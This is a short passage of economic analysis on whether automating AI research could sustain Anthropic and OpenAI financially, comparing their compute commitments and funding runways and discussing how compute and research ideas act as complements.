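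Research can speed up for a while without accelerating indefinitely, and that may be enough for a company with money in hand. Anthropic could cover its committed compute until late 2030 even if its revenue stayed flat, so automated research would have about four years to produce something customers would pay more for. During that time, it could replace sales growth, though Anthropic would still depend on its existing sales. OpenAI has much less time, because its investors already cover its losses and would have to pay for the research before they could see the results.

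If thinking and compute are complements, automating research also makes compute more valuable, because a company with 200 promising ideas gains more from an extra experiment than one with 20. The company then has a reason to spend more on chips and needs more money from revenue or investors to pay for them. That need would shrink only if σ were high enough for better thinking to replace experiments, or if algorithms improved fast enough for the existing chips to run many more experiments.
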